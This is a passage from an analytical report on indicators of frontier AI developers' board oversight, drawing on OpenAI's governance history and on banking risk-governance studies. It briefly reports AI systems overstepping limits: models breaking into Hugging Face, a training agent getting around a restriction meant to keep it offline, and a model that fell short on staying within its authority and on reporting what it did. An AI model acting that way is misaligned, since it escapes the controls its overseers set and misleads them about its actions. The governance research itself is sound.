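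The board's score for safety expertise probably fell at first. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that she was concerned the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The three directors elected in March 2024 had led a foundation, Sony's legal department and the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI said they knew how to run global organisations and deal with complex regulation. That experience is useful, but it doesn't help a director judge a test for dangerous capabilities. Zico Kolter, who has the knowledge to judge such tests, joined later in the year.

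Kolter stated under oath that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. This is the best public evidence that the new structure had some effect. To make such a request, the committee must have known about the model before its release. According to Toner and Zilis, the old board did not know about ChatGPT before its release. It is much less clear how thoroughly the committee examined the two models.

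### The pauses and the cancelled release of 2026

The trial ended in May 2026, so its witnesses could not describe the board's part in later events. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. In early September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this meant the model, with suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without human help.

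On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction intended to keep it offline. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in the same month, but the public accounts describe the company and its executives acting, not the board. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the cancellation by saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on staying within its authority and on communicating what it had done. Mint and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* both quote her, but neither names a director who took part in the decision.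 Mint's account of the Critical designation and the training pause also refers only to OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee may have asked for these decisions, approved them or learned of them afterwards, so the consequences alone don't show whether the board was engaged.

Some of this silence is unsurprising given the committee's powers. It can approve or halt a release, but it has nothing to block if executives decide against the release themselves, as they appear to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra would be a better test because OpenAI did release it, in the same month that it announced the Critical level. If the committee discussed that model, the minutes would show whether its members saw the test results before the release and whether they attached any conditions.

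The incident of 20 September also moved too quickly for part-time directors to usefully manage the response. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The directors could have approved rules beforehand on who must stop a run, and asked afterwards whether two and a half hours was too long. Evidence of their engagement would be in board papers from before and after the incident, not in an account of the day.

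### The indicators compared with the later evidence

| Indicator | Reading at the time | Later evidence | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to dismiss the chief executive, 2022–23 | Strong | The board used it, then reversed its decision after four days | Partly. The power was real, but most staff opposed its use |
| Directors who were not employees, 2022–23 | Six of nine, later three of six | The larger board learned of ChatGPT late, and the smaller one removed Altman | No. The score fell as the board became more willing to act |
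| Directors' AI expertise, 2022–23 | Very high | Former directors say they lacked reliable information | No |
| Safety committee, 2022–23 | None known | Former directors describe no dependable route for news of releases | Yes, as a warning |
| Published safety framework, 2022–23 | None until December 2023 | Toner says there were few formal processes and that the board had inaccurate information about them | Yes, if she is right |
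| Decision against management, November 2023 | As strong as possible | The cause was a loss of trust, and the directors made no full inquiry | No |
| Directors' safety expertise, early 2024 | Lower than before | A former employee shared the concern, but no evidence links it to a particular decision | Unclear |
| Safety committee, 2024 to May 2026 | Present, with growing powers | Its chair testified to two formal requests for a delay | Yes |
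| Paused training and a cancelled release, September 2026 | Strong | Public accounts describe executives acting, and the board's part is unknown | Impossible to say |

The second row is the most surprising. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with him. That happened after Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023. None of the three was an employee, so their departures reduced the board's share of independent members while making it easier to challenge the chief executive. Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, was an employee.

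In 2022 and 2023, the structures the board lacked were a better guide to its engagement with catastrophic risk than its members' impressive biographies. But the last column depends on judgement, and hindsight makes some answers look easier than they were. Another analyst might give the missing safety committee less weight, because a committee that relied on Altman for its information might have learned no more than the full board did.

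### Why one company can't settle the matter

The evidence about OpenAI exists because its directors and chief executive fell out and a wealthy former donor sued. A board that receives good information and settles disagreements quietly is much less likely to end up in court, so researchers who studied only boards exposed by lawsuits would probably overestimate how often boards fail. Other developers' directors might also have learned about important releases late but never been questioned about it under oath.

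The lawsuit also shaped what people disclosed. Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, wanted to show that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that the old board was careless. Neither side had much reason to ask how the directors interpreted a test of biological weapons risk, so the testimony covers personal trust in much more detail than catastrophic risk.

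An indicator can easily match a board's actual engagement at one company by luck. Suppose that half of all boards have a safety committee, half are engaged, and the two are unrelated. A randomly chosen board would still have both or neither half the time, so the committee would appear to be a good indicator. The chance of a match at all five of five such companies would be only about 3% (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Researchers would have to choose the five before knowing how the boards had behaved, and would need similar evidence from each. So far, only OpenAI has produced anything close to that evidence.

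## Whether the indicators predict better oversight

Researchers who design surveys and psychological tests usually check a new measure in four ways. Measures of frontier developers' boards have passed only one of these checks, coverage, and only partly.

| Test | What it asks | Result for measures of frontier developers' boards |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do experts agree that the measure covers the right things? | Partly passed. Experts endorse some structures, such as a risk committee |
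| Scoring | Do two people who score the same evidence reach the same result? | No published figures |
| Agreement | Does the measure match other measures of the same thing? | Not shown |
| Prediction | Does the measure forecast the outcomes people care about? | Not shown, apart from the comparison with later evidence about OpenAI |

### What experts recommend

The main evidence on coverage comes from a spring 2023 survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 replies, about half of them from people at AI companies. The experts rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Three of the statements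 concerned a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board.

| Practice | People who answered | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |

Support for committees and risk officers was high, but slightly below the average of 85.2% across all 50 practices. The questions about them were optional. If all 14 people who skipped the one on committees had opposed the idea, a majority of 59% (30 of 51) would still have supported it.

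Company staff supported risk committees more than academics did, and internal audit less. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk committees averaged 1.61 among staff and 1.00 among academics, while internal audit averaged 1.12 and 1.73. The groups were too small to rule out chance. If the difference is real, it may be partly because internal auditors would examine the staff's own work more closely than a committee of directors would.

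Schuett and colleagues suspect that the general wording of the statements raised agreement. It's easier to support "a board risk committee" than a committee with a particular budget and the power to stop a launch. They chose experts mainly for their work on AI safety and governance. They suggest that later surveys include people who study organisations or work in other dangerous industries, since these people might know more about what makes a committee effective.

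A bigger problem is that nobody asked the experts whether having what they recommended is good evidence that directors are engaged. An expert could think that every developer needs a risk committee and also that most such committees do very little. None of the 50 statements covered how often directors discuss catastrophic risk or how well they understand it, although one respondent suggested adding a board with technical expertise in AI safety.

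In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce risk. The ones that stood out were reporting safety incidents, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. None of these concerns the board directly. In the 2023 survey, too, the most popular practices were ways of testing and restricting models.

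### Two people coding the same minutes

The scoring test requires two people to work from the same records without conferring. In a fictional example, two researchers, Priya and Tom, each read the minutes for 100 agenda items and mark every item on which a director challenged management.

| | Tom: challenge | Tom: no challenge | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Priya: challenge | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Priya: no challenge | 6 | 84 | 90 |
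| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 items, but challenges are rare, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. One rater marks a challenge on 10% of items and the other on 12%. If they marked items at random at these rates, they would both mark a challenge on 1.2% of items (0.10 × 0.12) and both mark none on 79.2% (0.90 × 0.88), for a total of 80.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb.

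Priya and Tom found similar numbers of challenges, ten and 12, but they agreed on only six of the 16 items that at least one of them marked.

Suppose most of the disagreements came from questions such as "Are we comfortable with this?" The two researchers could agree to count a question only if the director asks for evidence, objects or proposes an alternative. On the next 100 items, Priya marks 10 and Tom marks 11, with nine in common. They agree on 97 items, and kappa rises to about 0.84. They now read the minutes in nearly the same way, but both could still be wrong about the meeting if the minutes describe it badly.

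No figure exists for how closely independent scorers would agree on the best-documented scores of frontier developers' governance. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score the governance criteria, then two others reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably caught careless mistakes. But a reviewer who has seen a score of 50% may accept it when they would have given 25% themselves, so the process doesn't measure independent agreement.

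They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores. An outsider could rate a sample of the same passages without looking at the scores, then calculate the agreement between the two sets of ratings. Because the scale runs from 0% to 100% in seven steps, the right statistic would be weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as less serious than one between 0% and 100%.

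### Four commercial governance ratings

Two good measures of the same thing should rank companies in roughly the same order. The governance ratings that investors bought for ordinary companies often failed to do so.

Daines, Gow and Larcker tested four of these commercial products in *Rating the Ratings* (2010). The ratings correlated only weakly with one another, even though their sellers presented all of them as measures of good governance. Daines and colleagues then checked whether the ratings predicted later events, including corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and stock returns. They concluded that the ratings didn't predict these outcomes well enough to support the sellers' claims. One rating that drew on accounting data did somewhat better. RiskMetrics, which sold one of the four ratings, also advised shareholders on how to vote, and its rating had little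 or no relation to that advice.

Daines and colleagues had ratings for many companies and studied fairly common outcomes, so a shortage of data does not explain their weak results. Anyone who builds a governance score for frontier developers will have far fewer companies to test it on, and should expect investors to ask why it would work better than those ratings.

### A risk management index for banks

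Banking is the closest precedent for predicting disaster from how a company oversees risk. Bank executives can profit from risks whose losses fall partly on others, and the 2007–2009 financial crisis put many banks under stress at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index from information that American banks had published, such as annual reports and proxy statements. It combines six facts about each bank in each year:

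- whether it has a chief risk officer
- whether that officer is an executive officer of the bank
- whether the officer is among its five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average committee that year

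Ellul and Yerramilli used a risk officer's pay as a proxy for influence, on the theory that a bank pays the officer more if it takes the job seriously. Banks had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, so the researchers had to estimate it for many risk officers. They combined the six facts using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to features that tend to occur together, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. But a feature can get a high weight because it is common at banks with the other features, even if it does nothing to reduce risk.

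Ellul and Yerramilli studied the 72 listed banks among the 100 largest in the United States at the end of 2007, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They averaged each bank's index for 2005 and 2006, then looked at how the bank did in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outscores five in six) had about 11% lower tail risk.

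The pattern also held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. In comparisons of the same bank across years, a rise of the same size in the index was associated with 13% lower tail risk a year later. At a typical bank, that would reduce the average fall on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

High-scoring banks seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed more fully for the banks' size. The index is also a limited measure of boards. Four of its six components describe the risk officer, who is an executive, and only two describe the board's committee, so the officers might account for most of the result.

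### Directors who understood finance

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2012) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk and did slightly better before the financial crisis, but did considerably worse during it. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the link between expertise and poor returns in the crisis was stronger at larger banks. The results during the crisis are the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge made directors better overseers.

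Minton and colleagues think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had produced the result by choosing friendly experts to approve their plans. Expert directors may have understood the business well and still backed the risks to increase the value of the shares.

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) reports similar results for a very different kind of bank. Among 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009, those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards may have been overconfident.

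For a frontier developer, these studies are a reason to record what directors are trying to achieve as well as what they know. A director who is an expert in AI and wants the company to win a race may use that expertise to help release a model sooner. OpenAI's directors have a duty to consider only the mission when they decide safety issues, and this duty is meant to prevent such behavior. The banking studies don't show whether it works, because bank directors had no equivalent duty.

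The two kinds of indicator can also move in opposite directions. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more financial experience among their independent directors tended to score lower on the risk management index, perhaps because experienced boards felt less need for a powerful risk officer. Adding one point for expert directors and one for a strong risk officer could therefore produce the same total for two banks that handled risk very differently.

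### Committees that banks chose and committees the law required

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to have a board risk committee. Some already had one, so researchers could compare voluntary committees with legally required ones.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks did not become less risky after the act forced them to set up a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially when the committee's members had more expertise in risk, but the evidence was mixed. These banks had smaller losses on the worst days but larger swings in their share price overall. Large banks that already had a committee in 2006 did no better in the financial crisis than those without one.

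Stulz and colleagues also interviewed risk committee chairs, who described active monitoring, regular contact with the chief risk officer, and little sign that committees simply approved what management proposed. Chairs have a reason to describe their committees favourably, but they also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which they would be unlikely to boast about.

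The six AI companies signed the White House Accord voluntarily but under government pressure, so the board committees it calls for may turn out more like those Dodd-Frank imposed on banks than those banks chose to create. This supports giving more weight to committees that predate the Accord.

Government pressure can lead to more than empty structures. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, covers the period after regulators demanded higher standards. Banks whose boards adopted risk appetite practices, which set out how much risk the bank will accept, performed better and had lower tail risk. Directors have to make a decision to adopt these practices, while they can satisfy a rule on committees just by forming one. Few AI companies have made the equivalent decision in public. None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored reached 25% for defining how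 much risk the company would tolerate.

### What else could explain the banking results

Cautious banks may choose both strong risk officers and safe investments, in which case the officers would be a sign of the bank's caution rather than the cause of its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks whose shares had fallen most on their worst days that year had weaker risk management afterwards, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This is consistent with each bank having a lasting culture. Further tests suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole link between stronger risk management and lower risk, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

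The study could also understate the benefit of strong risk controls. A bank that plans to take bigger risks may hire a stronger risk officer to manage them, which would make such officers look less effective than they were. The sample also included only banks that were still large at the end of 2007, so it left out any that had already collapsed. If those banks tended to have weak controls, omitting them would hide some of the benefit of strong ones.

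Reverse causation is a serious concern for the findings on expert directors. A bank that has decided to trade complicated securities needs directors who understand them, so it might appoint experts because it is taking more risk. Experts may also prefer to join ambitious, fast-growing banks. In either case, removing the experts from the board would not make the bank safer and might make it riskier.

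Selection could explain why voluntary committees did better than required ones, since the banks that chose them may have differed in other ways. Selection is less of a concern for the finding on required committees because the law determined which banks needed one, although banks could still choose when to comply before the deadline.

Reverse causation could also have hidden a real benefit of good governance in the study of commercial ratings. Companies often improve their governance after a scandal, so some highly rated companies may have a troubled past and more problems to come. Governance may therefore still make a difference, even though the weak results show that the ratings were poor guides for investors.

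Whether an indicator causes safer behavior or only accompanies it matters more to a regulator than to an investor. An investor can use the presence of a strong risk officer to predict which developers will behave cautiously, even if the officer is only a sign of a cautious culture. A regulator who wants to require every developer to appoint one needs evidence that the officer makes the company safer.

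### Nine companies and no catastrophe

A study like Ellul and Yerramilli's would be much harder to do for AI. They had 72 banks, 16 years of data and a crisis. Suppose a researcher scores nine frontier developers on their boards' engagement, ranks them, and later ranks them again by how safely they behaved. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a company's two positions and *n* is the number of companies, the formula is:

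1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With nine companies, the rank correlation is 1 − (sum of *d*²) / 120, where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. The correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 36, or about two places of movement for a typical company. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be strong for a measure of governance, the study would have only a little over a one in five chance of detecting it.

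Researchers could also find a correlation by chance. If they tested 20 independent indicators, none of which predicted better oversight, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). They could guard against this by publishing which indicators they plan to test, and how, before the outcomes are known.

Catastrophes provide almost nothing to test the indicators against, because none has happened. If nine companies go three years without one, that makes 27 company-years. Statisticians can estimate the highest risk consistent with that record using the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of observations to get an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence. Here, 3 / 27 means the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each company could still be as high as about 11%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe,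 or about 33 years for the nine companies.

Even this assumes that the risk stays the same each year and that one company's risk doesn't affect another's. Neither is likely. Models change quickly, so a safe record with the models of 2024 is weak evidence about those of 2027. The companies also copy one another's methods and could share a weakness. A single catastrophe wouldn't be enough to test the indicators either, because it would separate one company from the other eight without showing how to rank those eight.

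### Near misses, delayed releases and kept commitments

Researchers can't and shouldn't wait for catastrophes, so they need outcomes that occur more often, such as near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, for example when an agent escapes its restrictions without doing anything dangerous. Airlines have long used near misses to find weaknesses before an accident. Schuett and colleagues found that 96% of the experts they surveyed agreed that AI companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and other developers.

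The number of near misses a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose that Elm and Fir are two fictional developers. Elm has ten near misses in a year and detects 80% of them, while Fir has 20 and detects 25%. If both report everything they find, Elm reports eight and Fir reports five, so the safer company looks more dangerous. If the reports counted against Elm, it would also have a reason to look less hard.

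Researchers would learn more by asking who found each near miss and how quickly directors heard about it. A company that discovers most of its own problems is probably monitoring its models better than one that repeatedly learns of them from outsiders. These questions also relate more directly to the board's own work. But researchers would still have to show that near misses and catastrophes in AI have similar causes, as they often do in aviation.

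Delayed releases are easier to observe if the company announced a date beforehand, though a delay may have nothing to do with the board. A company that starts testing early may find and fix a danger without moving the date. Counting delays also risks circular reasoning, because a committee that can delay releases will naturally be linked to more delays. That link would show that the committee uses its power, but not that it delays the right models. To judge that, a researcher would need the test results and a record of what changed during the delay.

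Kept commitments are an attractive indicator because outsiders can often check them against a published promise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A missed commitment like this is a plausible sign of weak oversight, since directors could have asked before the release whether the model card was ready.

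But a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. If Elm makes 20 precise commitments and keeps 17, its score is 85%. Fir can score 100% by making two vague commitments and keeping both. Fir could also withdraw a commitment just before breaking it. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version did not. Grok 4 came out between the two versions and exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

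A fairer count would fix the list of commitments at the start of each year and record every one a company weakened or removed. It would also show how many commitments each company had made, so readers could see what a perfect score covered. Some changes would be reasonable, because a test can become obsolete within months. Companies could explain these changes in a public log, which Stelling and colleagues say is often missing.

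### How a published measure loses its value

Once a measure affects a company's reputation, share price or legal position, executives have a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, an engaged board might meet every month because it has a lot to discuss, but once a rating agency gives points for monthly meetings, a less engaged board can earn the same points by meeting for ten minutes a month.

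The measure can lose its value even if no one is dishonest. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40% of banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008. By then the title no longer distinguished one bank from another, but the officer's rank still did, since fewer than half of the banks had one among their five highest-paid executives in 2009. If a rating gave points for the officer's pay, banks could raise that too, although it would cost them more than creating a title.

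A popular measure can also make oversight worse by drawing effort away from things it doesn't cover. The bank committees that spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters had less time for other risks. A developer's safety committee could similarly spend time approving its answers to a governance survey instead of reading test results.

An indicator is most reliable when it is easy for an engaged board to satisfy and hard for a disengaged one. Birch, the fictional developer whose directors asked for ten attempts at each hacking task, could easily prove this because the request and the new results were already in its files. Alder's directors never asked for anything, so Alder would have to invent a request and produce results to match, which might be harder than having its directors ask a real question.

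### Rotating questions, evidence and random checks

Changing the questions each year would make gaming harder. A rater could keep a pool of 30 questions and choose ten each year, announcing them only after the year has ended, so that a company couldn't concentrate on the few things that earn points. A company that knew the whole pool could prepare for all 30, but a board that can answer 30 sensible questions about its oversight has probably done some of that oversight.

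The drawback of changing the questions is that a score may rise or fall because of the change. The rater could partly solve this by asking five of the questions every year and measuring change only on those. Companies would learn to prepare for these five, so a company that improved only on them would deserve a closer look. With so few developers, raters would also struggle to tell whether a new question was harder than the one it replaced.

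A second remedy is to require dated documents for each answer, which makes exaggeration harder but favours boards that write everything down. A director who settles a problem in a five-minute phone call may get no credit, even though a routine exchange gets credit if it is documented.

Random checks address a different weakness, which is that a rater seldom has time to verify everything. Suppose a company makes 40 claims about its board and four are false. A checker who picks claims at random has the following chance of finding at least one false claim:

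| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one false claim |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 95% |

Checking a quarter of the claims would therefore catch most companies that exaggerated this much, with far less work than checking them all. The calculation assumes that the checker can recognise a false claim from the records, which is realistic for claims about the date of a meeting but much less so for claims about the quality of a discussion. It also assumes that the company doesn't influence which claims are checked.

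Random checks would probably do the most of the three remedies to keep companies honest, but they need the most access. A rater working from public documents can rotate questions without anyone's permission and can ask for evidence, but can't inspect a developer's minutes. An auditor or regulator could do all three, as long as refusing counted against the company.
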